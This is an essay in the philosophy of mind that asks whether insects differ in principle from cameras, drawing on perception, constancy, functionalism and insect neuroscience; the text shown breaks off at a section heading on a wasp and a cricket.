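# Is there a principled difference between an insect and a camera? Responsiveness, agency and self-awareness as criteria for mind

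## The question and the two cases to be judged

Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about which things have minds. Almost everyone accepts that other people and dogs have them and that thermostats don't, but insects are disputed. A honeybee and a camera both take in light and change state in response, yet many people would attribute some kind of mind to the bee and none to the camera. That judgment may rest on a real difference between the two, or only on habit and sympathy. Deciding which is a question for the philosophy of mind, though part of the answer depends on what insects can do.

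### Wilkins's camera

In *What it is like to be a digital camera*, the philosopher John Wilkins (2010) argued that only complexity separates a camera from even a human being. He was arguing against qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a toothache feels, which many philosophers think no objective description can convey. He chose a camera because people understand how it works, so their intuitions about it are less likely to mislead them than their intuitions about a bat.

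Wilkins begins with the camera's hardware. Light falls on a charge-coupled device, which converts the intensity and wavelength at each receptor into an electrical signal, and the array of signals makes up the picture. Suppose Wilkins drops the camera in a corner of his living room and it takes a photograph. What is seeing the room like for the camera? Wilkins thinks we can easily answer this by looking at the photograph, or by getting down on the floor in that corner and closing one eye. He thinks this is a better reply than saying that cameras are the wrong kind of thing to have experiences, which assumes the point at issue.

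A formal description of what it is like to be the camera could take the form of a computer-aided design file, which can specify the room's lighting, surfaces and geometry to any precision, until the rendered image matches the photograph. Reading the file does not give anyone the view from the corner, but processing it in the right way does, so the gap between description and "experience" is one of processing technique and bandwidth. The file therefore specifies what it is like to be the camera "exactly, and without remainder". On Wilkins's view, a person is also a physical system that records its surroundings. People have higher resolution and receptors that cameras lack, but they do nothing qualitatively different, so if the camera needs no qualia, people don't need them either.

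Wilkins calls this a sorites, after the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. He accepts the conclusion that all people are what philosophers call zombies, beings that behave like conscious people but have no qualia. He told a reader that people still feel pain but have no pain qualia. He sees consciousness as a verbal convention, and being "typically conscious" as having enough systems that react to the environment in complex ways.

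On this view an insect is another recorder, more complex than a camera and less complex than a person. Someone who rejects Wilkins's conclusion because they are certain that people have experience might still accept that only complexity separates people from cameras, and so decide that a camera has a little experience too. Either way, the insect and the camera get the same treatment unless somebody can name a difference between them.

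Several of Wilkins's readers thought he had cheated. One wrote that a camera was unlikely to have any experience, and that if it did, the experience could only be of binary digits, from which a picture emerges only for the people who look at it. Another called a photograph the product of a human mind and compared the camera to a piece of chalk, which nobody thinks experiences writing. A third said that a full account would need both the formal description and a mapping from it to the camera's own qualia, and this mapping is the remainder that Wilkins denies.

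The objections seriously weaken the argument. A human viewer does the seeing at both crucial steps, the photograph and the rendered file. The file describes a living room from a certain corner but contains nothing about what happens inside the recorder, so finding no remainder in the file does not show that the recorder has none. The sorites is also weak, because a series without a sharp break can still have very different ends, and a difference of degree may be a real one.

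But the objections do not settle the bee's case. Activity in a bee's eye is also only a pattern of signals, and anyone who holds that the pattern is a picture *for the bee* needs to explain what makes it one. Processing alone is hardly enough. One reader pointed out that his camera corrects lens distortion, reduces noise and adjusts contrast before it stores an image, and he compared this to the unconscious processing that precedes human awareness.

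### Three questions inside one

"Does it have a mind?" combines at least three questions. Does the thing represent the world, so that its states can be right or wrong about something? Does it act for itself, towards goals that are its own? Does it have experience? The answers can differ. A road map represents a city, in a sense, but pursues no goals and presumably feels nothing. In *What is it like to be a bee?*, Barron and Klein (2018) separate information processing from experience in insects. They say everyone agrees that bees take in information and compute with it impressively, and that the open question is whether bees also feel. They add that rocks, plants and robots are, metaphorically, "dark inside". For robots this is an assertion, though many people would agree with it, and it is close to the reply that Wilkins called question-begging.

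The usual definition of experience comes from *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (Nagel 1974). An organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like *for* the organism". Nagel explains in a note that the phrase refers to how things are for the subject, not to what an experience resembles. Kneeling in the corner of the living room therefore shows a person only how the room looks to a human from floor level, just as imagining oneself hanging upside down in an attic shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does.

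Nagel also argued that describing what a system's states do cannot settle whether it has experience, because the same description might fit robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He conceded that such robots might be impossible, but thought nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. The computer scientist McDermott similarly describes a computer that makes all of a person's sensory discriminations but experiences nothing, though he presents this as how things look at first, not as a settled result. If either case is possible, a complete account of what a system represents might not settle whether it has experience.

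Nagel assumed that bats have experience and worried about what it was like, but it is doubtful whether insects have experience at all. He says he passed over wasps and flounders because people gradually lose faith that animals have experience as they move further from mammals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* separates the phenomenological question (what are an animal's experiences like?) from the distribution question (which animals have any?). The bee and the camera raise the distribution question. A narrower form of it concerns sentience, here meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though some authors use the word for experience of any kind. A creature could in principle have experience without sentience if, for example, it saw colours but nothing ever pleased or hurt it.

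Much depends on functionalism, the view that a state is a mental state of a certain type because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity might fill that role in humans. If a silicon state filled it in a hypothetical android, the android would be in pain on this account.

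A functionalist cannot deny that a camera has a mind just because of what it is made of. The rival identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. This seems to rule out the camera, but it also casts doubt on the bee's claim to a mind, because a bee's brain is very unlike a human one. Functionalism does not automatically help the bee either. If the role of pain includes anxiety and a belief about one's body, an insect might not fill it, so much depends on how detailed the functionalist makes the role.

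The doctrine that animals are machines, traditionally credited to Descartes, shows what happens when the questions are treated as one. Gerber and Hiernaux (2022), in *Plants as machines*, give the standard reading: only humans have an immaterial mind, other animals are only bodies, and reflexes explain everything they do. Cottingham (1978), in *Brute to the Brutes*, divided the doctrine into seven claims, from "animals are machines" through "animals do not think" to "animals are totally without feeling", and doubted that Descartes held the last. A machine that does not think could still feel. Gerber and Hiernaux believe that few people now apply the machine view to vertebrates but that it remains the default for other organisms. That may be changing among scientists. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, judges the idea that many invertebrates have experience less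 controversial than it once was.

### What would make the difference principled

People who defend the difference usually point to some feature that the bee has and the camera lacks. Such a feature can be a criterion, meaning a necessary or sufficient condition for having a mind or experience, or a marker, which only raises the probability. The encyclopedia entry on animal consciousness compares markers to the shininess by which people identified gold before anyone knew about atomic structure. Plenty of shiny things are not gold, and even a long list of markers would probably not guarantee experience. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, likewise distinguished "potentially consciousness-indicating features" from necessary or sufficient conditions in a 2017 report.

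The distinction affects what we can conclude from Nagel's robots. If they are possible, behaviour and function are not sufficient for experience, but behaviour and function could still be evidence of it. Similarly, a fever gives a doctor some reason to suspect influenza, even though each can occur without the other. Researchers disagree about which markers indicate experience, a difficulty that did not arise with early markers of gold. People with different theories of consciousness tend to favour different markers, so choosing a marker can mean assuming a theory.

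A feature marks a principled difference if it meets three conditions. It has to sort the cases, with insects on one side and cameras on the other. Responding to light fails here at once. It must also have some support other than the fact that it delivers the wanted answer. A fair way to test this is to state the feature without mentioning insects or cameras and then apply it to a case that nobody had in mind when choosing it. Somebody who proposes "moves about by itself", meets a robot that moves about by itself, and promptly changes the requirement to "moves about by itself and is alive" has probably started from the verdict. (Being alive might matter all the same, but then it needs an argument of its own.)

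The last condition is that the feature must be relevant to the question asked. Having six legs perfectly distinguishes bees from cameras but is relevant to none of the three questions. More often, a feature is relevant to one question but not obviously to the others. For example, a good test for representation may show a principled difference in what bees and cameras represent, and so answer part of Wilkins's challenge, while leaving open whether either feels anything.

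### The insect and the four cameras

The insect is a honeybee or a bumblebee. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that a honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons in a brain of roughly one cubic millimetre, and that about 430,000 of them are in the optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes. Drones have about 1,150,000 neurons. Barron and Klein put the worker's total roughly five orders of magnitude below the human total.

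A single brain cell count for bumblebees would be unreliable. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, point out that larger bumblebees have larger brains, but nobody has determined whether they also have more brain cells. In the desert bee they studied, *Centris pallida*, females averaged 1.44 million brain cells and males 0.89 million. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge*, note that few such counts exist for insects.

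The fruit fly is the better case where wiring matters. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the whole brain of one adult female from electron microscope images and found 139,255 neurons with about 50 million synapses between them. In *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, Raji and Potter (2021) broke down the tissue, counted labelled cell nuclei and found an average of 199,380 neurons. That is over 40 per cent more, so insect neuron counts are best taken as approximate.

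Results for bees and flies do not necessarily hold for every insect. One wasp species has only 215 brain neurons with nuclei, though insects this small still fly, mate and search for hosts.

"The camera" is even vaguer, and a defender of the insect can win too easily by picking a primitive one. It helps to define four versions instead of using particular products. Each adds something that a critic might say the previous one lacked.

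- The bare sensor is an array of light-sensitive elements. Each gives a signal that depends on the light falling on it, and nothing in the device uses the signals.
- The automatic camera uses its own signals to adjust itself. If the image is too dark it lengthens the exposure, and it moves the lens until edges are sharp. Its designers fixed what counts as too dark or too blurred.
- The tracking camera has learned from examples to recognise certain objects, and it turns on a motorised mount to keep them in view.
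- The robot camera rides on a mobile robot that monitors its battery and drives to a charger when the charge runs low. It also holds a model of its own body, with the size and position of its parts, and uses the model to plan its movements.

The camera in Wilkins's living room falls somewhere between the bare sensor and the automatic camera. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has used a camera chip to discuss a separate question: whether many parts form one system. Barron and Klein's closest example to the robot camera is the Green Brain Project, whose researchers had begun to build a drone that behaves like a honeybee in complex environments.

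Each proposed feature raises three questions: do insects have it, could a camera have it (and which of the four cameras is the first to have it), and does having it bear on having experience? Experiments on animals are the best way to answer the first. The answer to the second depends mostly on how strictly the feature is defined, because a loose definition will include the automatic camera and a very demanding one may exclude the bee. If the robot camera has the feature, anyone who considers the feature sufficient for experience must either accept that the robot has experience or say what else is needed, and "it is only a machine" is not an adequate answer. The third question is the hardest, because no instrument detects experience and every argument that a feature indicates experience relies on a disputed view of how the two are connected.

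## Does it only react, or does it perceive?

A bee and a camera both respond to light, so that response does not distinguish them. Responsiveness in general does not either, because even a puddle responds to warmth by evaporating, and a water wheel responds to a rising stream by turning faster.

Requiring a response to serve a purpose does not help much. Maher, in *Perceiving Plants*, discusses the oat seedling, which bends towards a lamp and then bends the other way if someone moves the lamp to its other side. Unlike the puddle's evaporation, the bending serves a purpose, since it gets the plant more light. But a water wheel also serves a purpose, driving the mill, and nobody thinks it perceives the water. The reply is that the miller gives the wheel its purpose and repairs it, whereas a plant's responses serve to maintain the plant, so some of them plausibly count as perceptions. That may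 be right about living things and their goals, but it puts daffodils and honeybees in the same class. We need a stricter test if we suspect that bees perceive and daffodils don't.

### Tropisms and thermostats

From about 1890 the physiologist Jacques Loeb argued that much insect movement is tropism, an oriented response that an outside force such as light or gravity imposes on a body, as it does on a growing shoot. On his account, if a lamp stands to the left of a moth, the left eye receives more light than the right, so the muscles that turn the moth to the left pull harder. The moth turns until both eyes receive the same amount of light. The muscles on both sides then pull equally, and it travels straight into the lamp. Loeb did not need to suppose that the moth wanted the light or noticed where it was. His theory also predicts that a light-seeking insect with one eye blackened will circle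 towards the open eye, as many do.

Loeb's best-known case was the caterpillar of the brown-tail moth, which climbs to the tips of branches in spring, where the first buds open. The climb looks like a search for food. Loeb put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window and leaves at the other. They gathered at the window end and starved. Once a caterpillar has eaten, light stops attracting it, so it can crawl back down a bare branch.

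Loeb's theory was too simple to serve as a general theory of insects. The zoologist Samuel Mast later found that drone-flies with one eye covered could still head fairly directly for a light, which a simple balance of two muscles does not explain. Tropisms are not simple even in plants. Matthen, in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, reports that wheat seedlings respond to sums and differences of stimuli over different timescales, and that pea tendrils rubbed in the dark will coil if light reaches them within two hours. Still, Loeb showed with his caterpillars that behaviour can look like the pursuit of food when it is not, so a well-aimed movement is not enough to establish perception.

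In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that a thermostat has three beliefs: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is all right. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, because the mechanism is so simple. He still thought the description was legitimate, and useful as the first in a series that leads to machines too complicated to understand part by part. He compared including the thermostat to keeping zero and one in the number system, although nobody would need numbers if no collection ever had more than one member.

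The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, and asked readers to consider what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have such beliefs.

Searle is surely right about thermostats, but his argument assumes its conclusion, and it wouldn't help with a bee, where people disagree about the facts. It is better to ask what the thermostat's state lacks. If someone puts a hot lamp under a thermostat in a freezing room, the metal strip inside bends and the heating goes off. McCarthy could call this a false belief about the room. We could equally say that the strip has responded correctly to its own temperature, and nothing in the device makes one description better than the other.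 A state that can be wrong about the room must be connected to the room by more than a response to whatever reaches the sensor.

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers tentatively suggested that a thermostat might have very simple experience. He had proposed that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect, and a thermostat has three information states. He also pointed out that experience presumably gets simpler from people to mice to simpler creatures, with no obvious point at which it stops. He expected nothing like thought or self-awareness in a thermostat, and he considered even a comparison with seeing plain black, white or grey too rich. If Chalmers is right, the bee and the camera both have experience and differ only in how much structure it has. But his case depends on his principle about information, which he did not claim to have proved. It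 also does not address perception, because the thermostat would have experience without being able to get anything right or wrong.

### A fly's motion detector

Loeb's account of the muscles was largely guesswork. A later account of insect turning is precise enough to use in calculations. When a striped drum rotates around a fly or beetle, the insect turns with the stripes. In ordinary life, this response would help it hold a straight course. In 1956, Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt drew on experiments with a beetle to propose a circuit that explains the response.

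The circuit takes signals from two neighbouring light receptors, left and right. One branch delays the left signal and multiplies it by the undelayed right signal. The other branch does the same with left and right swapped. The circuit then subtracts the second product from the first. Suppose it takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, the delay is one reading, and a spot of brightness 3 passes from left to right. The left receptor reads 3, 0, 0 and the right reads 0, 3, 0. After the delay, the left signal is 0, 3, 0, which coincides with the right signal and gives a product of 9. In the other branch the two signals never coincide, so the product is 0 and the circuit's output is 9.

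| What happens | First product | Second product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot moves left to right | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Spot moves right to left | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Lamp lights both receptors for two readings | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Spot twice as bright moves left to right | 36 | 0 | +36 |

A positive output turns the fly to the right and a negative one turns it to the left. Without the subtraction, a flicker over the whole scene, as with the lamp, would look like movement. One weakness is that the output also depends on brightness. In the last row, the spot moves at the same speed as before but the output is four times as large, so the output alone is not enough to distinguish a faster object from a brighter one.

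For a regular striped pattern the average output is proportional to

C² × sin(2πd/λ) × sin(2πfτ)

where C is the contrast of the stripes, d is the angle between the receptors, λ is the angle after which the pattern repeats, f is the number of repeats that pass each second, and τ is the delay. With a delay of 50 milliseconds the last term is largest when five repeats pass each second. A pattern that repeats every 20 degrees reaches this rate at 100 degrees per second, and one that repeats every 40 degrees reaches it at 200. So the circuit responds to how often stripes pass and not to how fast they move, and flies in drums do roughly the same. The formula also predicts a mistake. If the receptors are 2 degrees apart and the pattern repeats every 3 degrees, the middle term is sin 240°, or about −0.87, and the output has the wrong sign. Flies in drums with very fine stripes really do turn backwards.

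The wiring in a fly's brain is more elaborate than this and has more than two inputs, but the principle of comparing a delayed signal with an undelayed one is still well supported. Any two neighbouring elements on a camera chip can also supply the two signals, and Reid Harrison and Christof Koch built a silicon version of the circuit in 2000. A robot steered by such a chip would follow the stripes as the fly does and would make the same mistake when the stripes were very fine. The insect and the camera do not differ in principle in this one response.

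### Burge's line between registration and perception

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher of mind Tyler Burge distinguished registration from perception, a distinction that many later writers use or attack. A system registers a condition outside it when one of its states varies reliably with that condition. It perceives when one of its states presents something in the surroundings as being a certain way, so that the state can be accurate or inaccurate. In *Perception* (2014), Burge calls perception the most primitive type of representational state. He identifies it by perceptual constancy, the capacity to keep track of one property while the stimulation reaching the sensor changes.

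The size of a flower shows why constancy might matter so much. A flower 2 centimetres wide seen from 20 centimetres away fills about the same angle at the eye as one 4 centimetres wide seen from 40 centimetres away. The image alone therefore does not determine the flower's size, and the same is true of colour, shape and distance. Since Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, psychologists have tried to explain how visual systems usually get correct results from such ambiguous images. Burge calls the regularities they have found formation principles. They describe how the visual system favours causes of an image that are likely in the animal's normal environment, for instance by using cues to distance to correct for the size of the image. The animal does not know or apply these principles, any more than a planet applies the laws of motion.

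Burge argues, roughly, that if a state only follows what happens at the sensor, the stimulation explains it completely, and calling the state accurate or inaccurate adds nothing. For example, the output of the fly's motion detector rises with contrast and with the rate at which stripes pass, and saying that the fly is right or wrong about speed explains nothing further. But if a state stays the same when the flower's image shrinks with distance, and changes when a larger flower produces the same image, an explanation has to mention the size of the flower. Because the formation principles rely on what is usually true, they sometimes produce a state that fits a size the flower does not have. Psychologists explain illusions this way, so they need the idea of accuracy.

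Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use an example about frogs from the philosopher Peter Schulte. Early researchers thought that certain cells in a frog's eye triggered its feeding response whenever a small dark spot moved across the retina. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot if a large, distant object causes it, and do respond to a large spot if a small, close object causes it. The response therefore depended largely on the object's real size.

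Burge insists that accuracy differs from usefulness. A nervous bird that flies off at every rustle may live longer than a calm one, although most of its alarms are false. This is his main objection to theories that define representation by biological function alone. In such theories, a state goes wrong when it fails to contribute to survival, but an inaccurate state can still help an animal survive, and an accurate one can fail to help.

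Several critics think Burge relies too heavily on constancy. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, complains that Burge simply stipulates that representation requires it. Burge finds few constancies in smell, taste or the sense of heat, and concludes that these are largely not perceptual, but a person's sense of temperature surely sometimes misrepresents how hot an object is. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, accepts Burge's distinction between perceiving and registering but doubts how he applies it. Burge treats a salmon that follows a scent upstream to its spawning ground as merely registering concentrations. Yet the fish seems to treat the smell as the same while the stimulation keeps changing, which looks like constancy.

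Both complaints are reasonable, but they mostly concern whether constancy is necessary for perception. The comparison between bees and cameras depends more on whether it is sufficient, and Burge says that it is.

### What bees keep constant

Bees suit experiments on constancy because they return to a feeder many times. In the late 1980s Annette Werner, Randolf Menzel and Christian Wehrhahn trained honeybees to collect sugar water at one patch in a display of many colours. They then changed the mixture of ultraviolet, blue and longer-wavelength light that fell on the display. The bees mostly stayed with the patch that had the original surface colour. If they had been going by the light that entered their eyes, they should have moved to whichever patch now reflected the familiar mixture. Their colour constancy was good but incomplete, as it is in humans.

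Adrian Horridge, Shaowu Zhang and Miriam Lehrer also reported in 1992 that bees could learn to pick out a disc of a certain real size while its distance varied, so they could not rely on the angle it filled in their view. The bees had to combine that angle with some measure of distance, which they probably got from how quickly the disc's image moved as they flew. This task is similar to the flower example, and the motion detector described above could not do it alone.

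Burge accepts that some insects perceive. He wrote in 2014 that "representational mind begins with bees, spiders, locusts, and preying mantises" (quoted in Morgan 2018, *Mindless accuracy*). In *Origins of Objectivity*, as Schwarz points out, Burge denied that bees rely on perceptual capacities when they fly fast along a route. Schwarz takes him to mean that the bee's visual states generally lack content, but Burge's two statements are compatible if a bee can perceive in some tasks and not in others. Bees flying down a narrow tunnel keep to the middle by matching the speeds at which the two walls sweep across their eyes. They can do this even if the stripes on the two walls have different widths, so their visual system does better than the simple correlation circuit. But they are still matching image motion, and the explanation need not mention how far away each wall is. The same bee might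 register image motion on its way to a meadow and perceive the colour of a flower when it arrives.

One response is therefore not enough to classify a whole animal as perceiving or only reacting. A bee has many visual systems, and the evidence that it perceives concerns only some of them.

### Plants that sense

Plants are a useful check on tests devised with animals in mind. Matthen argues, without relying on constancy, that plants sense but do not perceive. For him, to perceive something is to sense it *as* distinct from oneself. A person holding a ball feels it as something that could fall, and a person who sees a shady spot down the road sees it as somewhere to walk to. Sensing requires less. A living thing senses if it has organs that take up different states in different circumstances and each state has the biological function of triggering the right response.

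Plants easily meet the second definition. If a gardener lays a potted plant on its side, dense particles inside special cells sink to the new lowest point, the cells send a signal, and the stem grows more on its lower side until it points upwards. The plant is responding to gravity, an external force. But Matthen points out that responding to something external is not the same as representing it as external, and nothing in this process uses the difference between the plant and its surroundings.

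The Venus flytrap seems a harder case, because it catches prey. Matthen shows that three rules are enough to explain how it does so. A touch on a trigger hair puts a resting trap on alert, another touch during the alert snaps it shut, and about 20 seconds without another touch returns it to rest. Chemicals that build up and decay could carry out all three rules, and none of the rules requires a state that represents the fly or its location.

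Roots that grow around a rock look even more intelligent. A root that could only follow rising concentrations of nutrients would get stuck at the rock, because every way around it leads through poorer soil at first. Matthen gives two explanations that are simpler than supposing the root represents the better soil on the far side. The root is sensitive to pressure, moisture and gravity as well as nutrients, so it can follow one of these along the surface of the rock. Growing tips also circle slightly all the time, as Charles Darwin and his sons observed, so chance can carry a root past a place where nutrients alone would have held it.

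By contrast, an animal crossing open ground to a distant goal has to keep track of where the goal is in relation to itself if it is to correct its course after an obstacle hides the goal. Matthen thinks bees meet his standard because they pick up food far away and carry it to the nest, whether or not they have a full map of the area. He is stricter about particular abilities, and denies that an ant that takes its bearings from polarised sunlight thereby represents the sun as an object separate from itself.

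Matthen's distinction separates daffodils from bees quite well, but it is less useful for separating bees from machines. The robot camera finds its charger across a room, steers round a chair and uses a model of its own body to avoid collisions. Matthen treats this kind of behaviour as evidence of perception in animals. He was comparing animals with plants when he wrote that only animals perceive, and his reasons do not rule out perception in the robot. Excluding the robot on the grounds that it has no self to distinguish from other things would require a separate account of what a self is.

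### A plant's clock and a camera's white balance

Morgan presents the strongest challenge to Burge. He grants that minds and mindless systems differ in an important way, but argues that neither constancy nor accuracy captures the difference. His two main examples are a plant and a camera.

The plant example is the circadian clock, a network of chemical reactions that runs on a cycle of roughly 24 hours. Light and temperature keep it in step with the day. Some plants use it to turn their leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise. Thale cress, a small weed, uses its clock to build up a chemical defence at the time of day when insects are most likely to attack. Biologists explain these successes by the clock's accuracy, and they test the explanation by altering the clock's genes or raising plants under artificial days. So accuracy does explain something here, although Morgan assumes that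 plants have no minds.

Burge has answered part of this. He wrote in 2010 that sensitivity to times of day can come purely from rhythms in the body, and in 2014 that no science treats a plant's internal states as things that can be accurate or true. Morgan replies that the first point underestimates the clock, which has to combine several ambiguous cues with its own rhythm, and that scientists who study plant clocks do treat the plant's internal states this way.

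Burge distinguishes accuracy from usefulness, so he could still say that "accurate" is a loose way of saying "useful" here. To block this reply, Morgan imagines an insect that evolves to attack a little later than the others, when the plant's defence has normally run down. The plant's clock would then harm the plant precisely because it kept good time. He also describes a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors have lived in darkness for some two million years, and whose clock now runs on a cycle of about 47 hours. That clock helps to regulate the fish's metabolism but no longer tracks anything outside, so calling it accurate or inaccurate would be pointless. The contrast suggests that accuracy is a real feature of the plant's clock.

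Morgan's argument is stronger here. We could describe the clock purely as chemicals that vary with the sun, but we could also describe a bee's colour vision purely as signals that vary with surfaces. If talking about accuracy helps us understand the bee's vision, it also helps to some extent with the clock. The clock can be right or wrong about only one thing, the time of day. That may be a good reason to deny it a mind, but Burge gave a different one.

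The camera example is white balance, the correction that keeps a sheet of paper looking white under both a yellowish bulb and a blue sky. One common method assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey. Suppose the sensor's readings average 120 for red, 100 for green and 80 for blue across a picture. The camera multiplies every red reading by 100/120 and every blue reading by 100/80. A sheet of paper that first gave 240, 200 and 160 now gives 200 for all three, which is neutral. Morgan points out that the method uses an assumption about the world to separate the colour of a surface from the colour of the light, which is more than filtering or averaging a signal. Some white-balance methods come directly from theories of human vision that Burge himself cites as models of good perceptual psychology.

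The method can also produce something like an illusion. If a brick wall fills the picture in white light and gives average readings of 150, 100 and 50, the same correction turns the wall grey. A formation principle that usually works gives the wrong result here because the scene is unusual, which is how Burge explains perceptual error in animals.

Constancy therefore separates the bee from the bare sensor but not from the automatic camera. Morgan considers several replies Burge might give. One is that the camera's assumptions are too crude. Machines have often fallen short of human colour constancy, but a bee's constancy is also incomplete, and Burge never sets a minimum level of complexity. Another is that only organisms have needs that tie their formation principles to an environment. But engineers fit the camera's principles to the environment too, and Burge is open to extending his account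 of representation to artificial systems.

Burge could deny that white balance is true constancy. In *Origins of Objectivity*, he says that constancy can't be an independent criterion of perception, because the idea of constancy already includes the idea of perceptual representation, and that scientists have to identify the real cases. But this would make the test much less useful in disputed cases, since we would need to know whether the camera perceives before we could say whether it has constancy.

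### Whose function is it?

The most natural reply, which extends a remark about photographs by one of Wilkins's readers, is that the camera's corrected colours are only for the people who look at the picture. Nothing in the automatic camera depends on the wall being red. If the wall comes out grey, the photographer is annoyed but the camera works as before. Philosophers call such content derived, because it comes from somebody else's purposes or interpretations, as the word "red" gets its meaning from speakers. Morgan agrees that this is probably right about the camera's colours. But he notes that if Burge gives this reply, he can no longer say that constancy is enough for representation and has to explain what makes the bee's case different.

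The reply also applies to fewer cameras than it seems to. The automatic camera's exposure readings control its shutter, and the tracking camera turns its mount according to what it has recognised, so these states do have a function inside the machine. Anyone defending the reply then has to argue that this function is not the camera's own, because a designer chose it.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gave an account of how a state could acquire a function that nobody had assigned to it. In one of his examples, a jay eats a monarch butterfly and vomits, because the butterfly fed on poisonous milkweed as a caterpillar. Before this meal, some state of the jay's brain already varied with the presence of orange and black wings, but it had no particular effect on what the jay ate. Dretske calls this kind of variation indication, and it is the same as registration. The bad experience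 changes the jay's brain so that the state now makes the jay refuse such butterflies, and the change happens because of what the state indicates. From then on, the state has the function of indicating that kind of butterfly. If something else triggers it, the state misrepresents, by a standard that the jay's own history has set.

A thermostat's metal strip also controls the heating because of what it indicates, but an engineer set it up to do so. Natural selection is an intermediate case. Some moths dive when they hear a bat because moths with that wiring survived. Dretske thought selection explains why moths with such wiring exist, but does not make the content of a moth's state explain its behaviour. So a purely inborn response would not qualify in his strict sense. Bees meet this standard much better because they learn which colours and scents lead to food. A honeybee's response to blue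 after it has found sugar there several times fits Dretske's account quite closely.

Using learning as the criterion leaves some cases unclear. Morgan cites a 2016 experiment by Monica Gagliano and colleagues in which pea seedlings appeared to learn to grow towards a draught that had previously come with light. If they did, a plant can have a state whose function it acquired in its own lifetime. In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants and found no such learning. This weakens the objection, but nobody has shown that plants cannot learn in this way.

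It is also hard to say exactly what a learned state represents. Buckner explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories that look back to an animal's history struggle to give its states definite contents while also allowing for mistakes. The jay later refuses a viceroy, a different butterfly with similar wings. If its state means "monarch", this is an error. But during learning the state arguably indicated only orange and black wings, which the viceroy also has. If the content is described broadly enough to match that history, most of the errors disappear.

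The tracking camera is the most interesting test of Dretske's idea. No engineer set its internal connections one by one. It learned from examples, and the connections have the strengths they do because they helped it to tell, say, dogs from bicycles. Neither the camera nor the bee chose what counts as success. Engineers picked the camera's examples and correct answers, and natural selection made sugar a success for the bee before it hatched. A critic who says that any function the camera has is really the engineers' therefore faces a similar question about the bee. The more important difference seems to be that sugar keeps the bee alive, whereas nothing goes better or worse for the camera when it recognises a dog. A robot camera that learned which marks on a wall lead to a charger would be much closer to the bee, since it would have to get them right to keep running. This difference is about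 whether a system has goals of its own, which perception alone cannot settle.

Adams and Maher propose another way to distinguish a system's own standards from borrowed ones. A window that ought to be shut cannot shut itself, so the standard belongs to whoever wants it shut. They think that a system really represents only if it can change what it does in response to its own inaccuracies, even if it doesn't always do so. Even human constancy mechanisms fail this test, because they get the sizes of distant things wrong in predictable ways and cannot correct these errors by themselves, though they may belong to a larger system that can.

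A camera that relies on its owner to correct its white balance obviously fails. It is less clear whether a bee passes. When a bee lands on an empty flower and later avoids that colour, it corrects its choice of flower, but its colour vision may be working exactly as before. Adams and Maher use the example of vervet monkeys. Adults may train infants to give alarm calls only for real predators, though Adams and Maher describe the evidence as uncertain. If perception requires this kind of correction, the bee may fail along with the camera. That is a reason to doubt that simple perception requires it, since such correction is more like learning to judge.

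### Perceiving and feeling

If a bee perceives colours and sizes, and its states have functions of their own, it represents its surroundings correctly or incorrectly by a standard that does not depend on anyone looking at its brain. Whether it also has experience is a separate question. In *Perception*, Burge names two marks of mind, consciousness and representation, and sets out to discuss only the second. He does not think a perceptual state has to be conscious.

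Coliva notes that on this view blindsight would apparently be a case of perception. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in some region of their visual field. When experimenters ask them to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. If such a person perceives a ball on the left without experiencing seeing it, then a bee might also perceive a flower without experience.

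Failing the test doesn't rule out experience either. By Burge's own account, pain and most smells involve no constancy and so are not perception, but people experience both. An insect with no constancies might therefore still feel something.

Some philosophers connect representation and experience more tightly. Morgan mentions David Bourget's view that any state with content of its own, as opposed to derived content, is an experience. Combined with Morgan's account of circadian clocks, this view implies that a plant experiences the time of day. Bourget could reject the account of clocks, and most people would probably want him to. But then the reason for denying that the plant has experiences would have to be something other than the fact that its clock can be wrong.

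## Is its behaviour fixed or flexible?

A bee that perceives a flower might still respond to it by rote. People who deny that insects have minds have often relied on this possibility to make an argument from instinct, which is species-typical behaviour that develops without learning. They claim that an insect's cleverest-looking actions are rigid instincts, in which each step triggers the next whether or not the sequence is achieving anything. They also claim that anything that works this way is a mere machine, and conclude that an insect has no more of a mind than a camera has. Biologists can test the claim about rigidity, and the best-known evidence for it is a story about a wasp.

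### The wasp and the cricket

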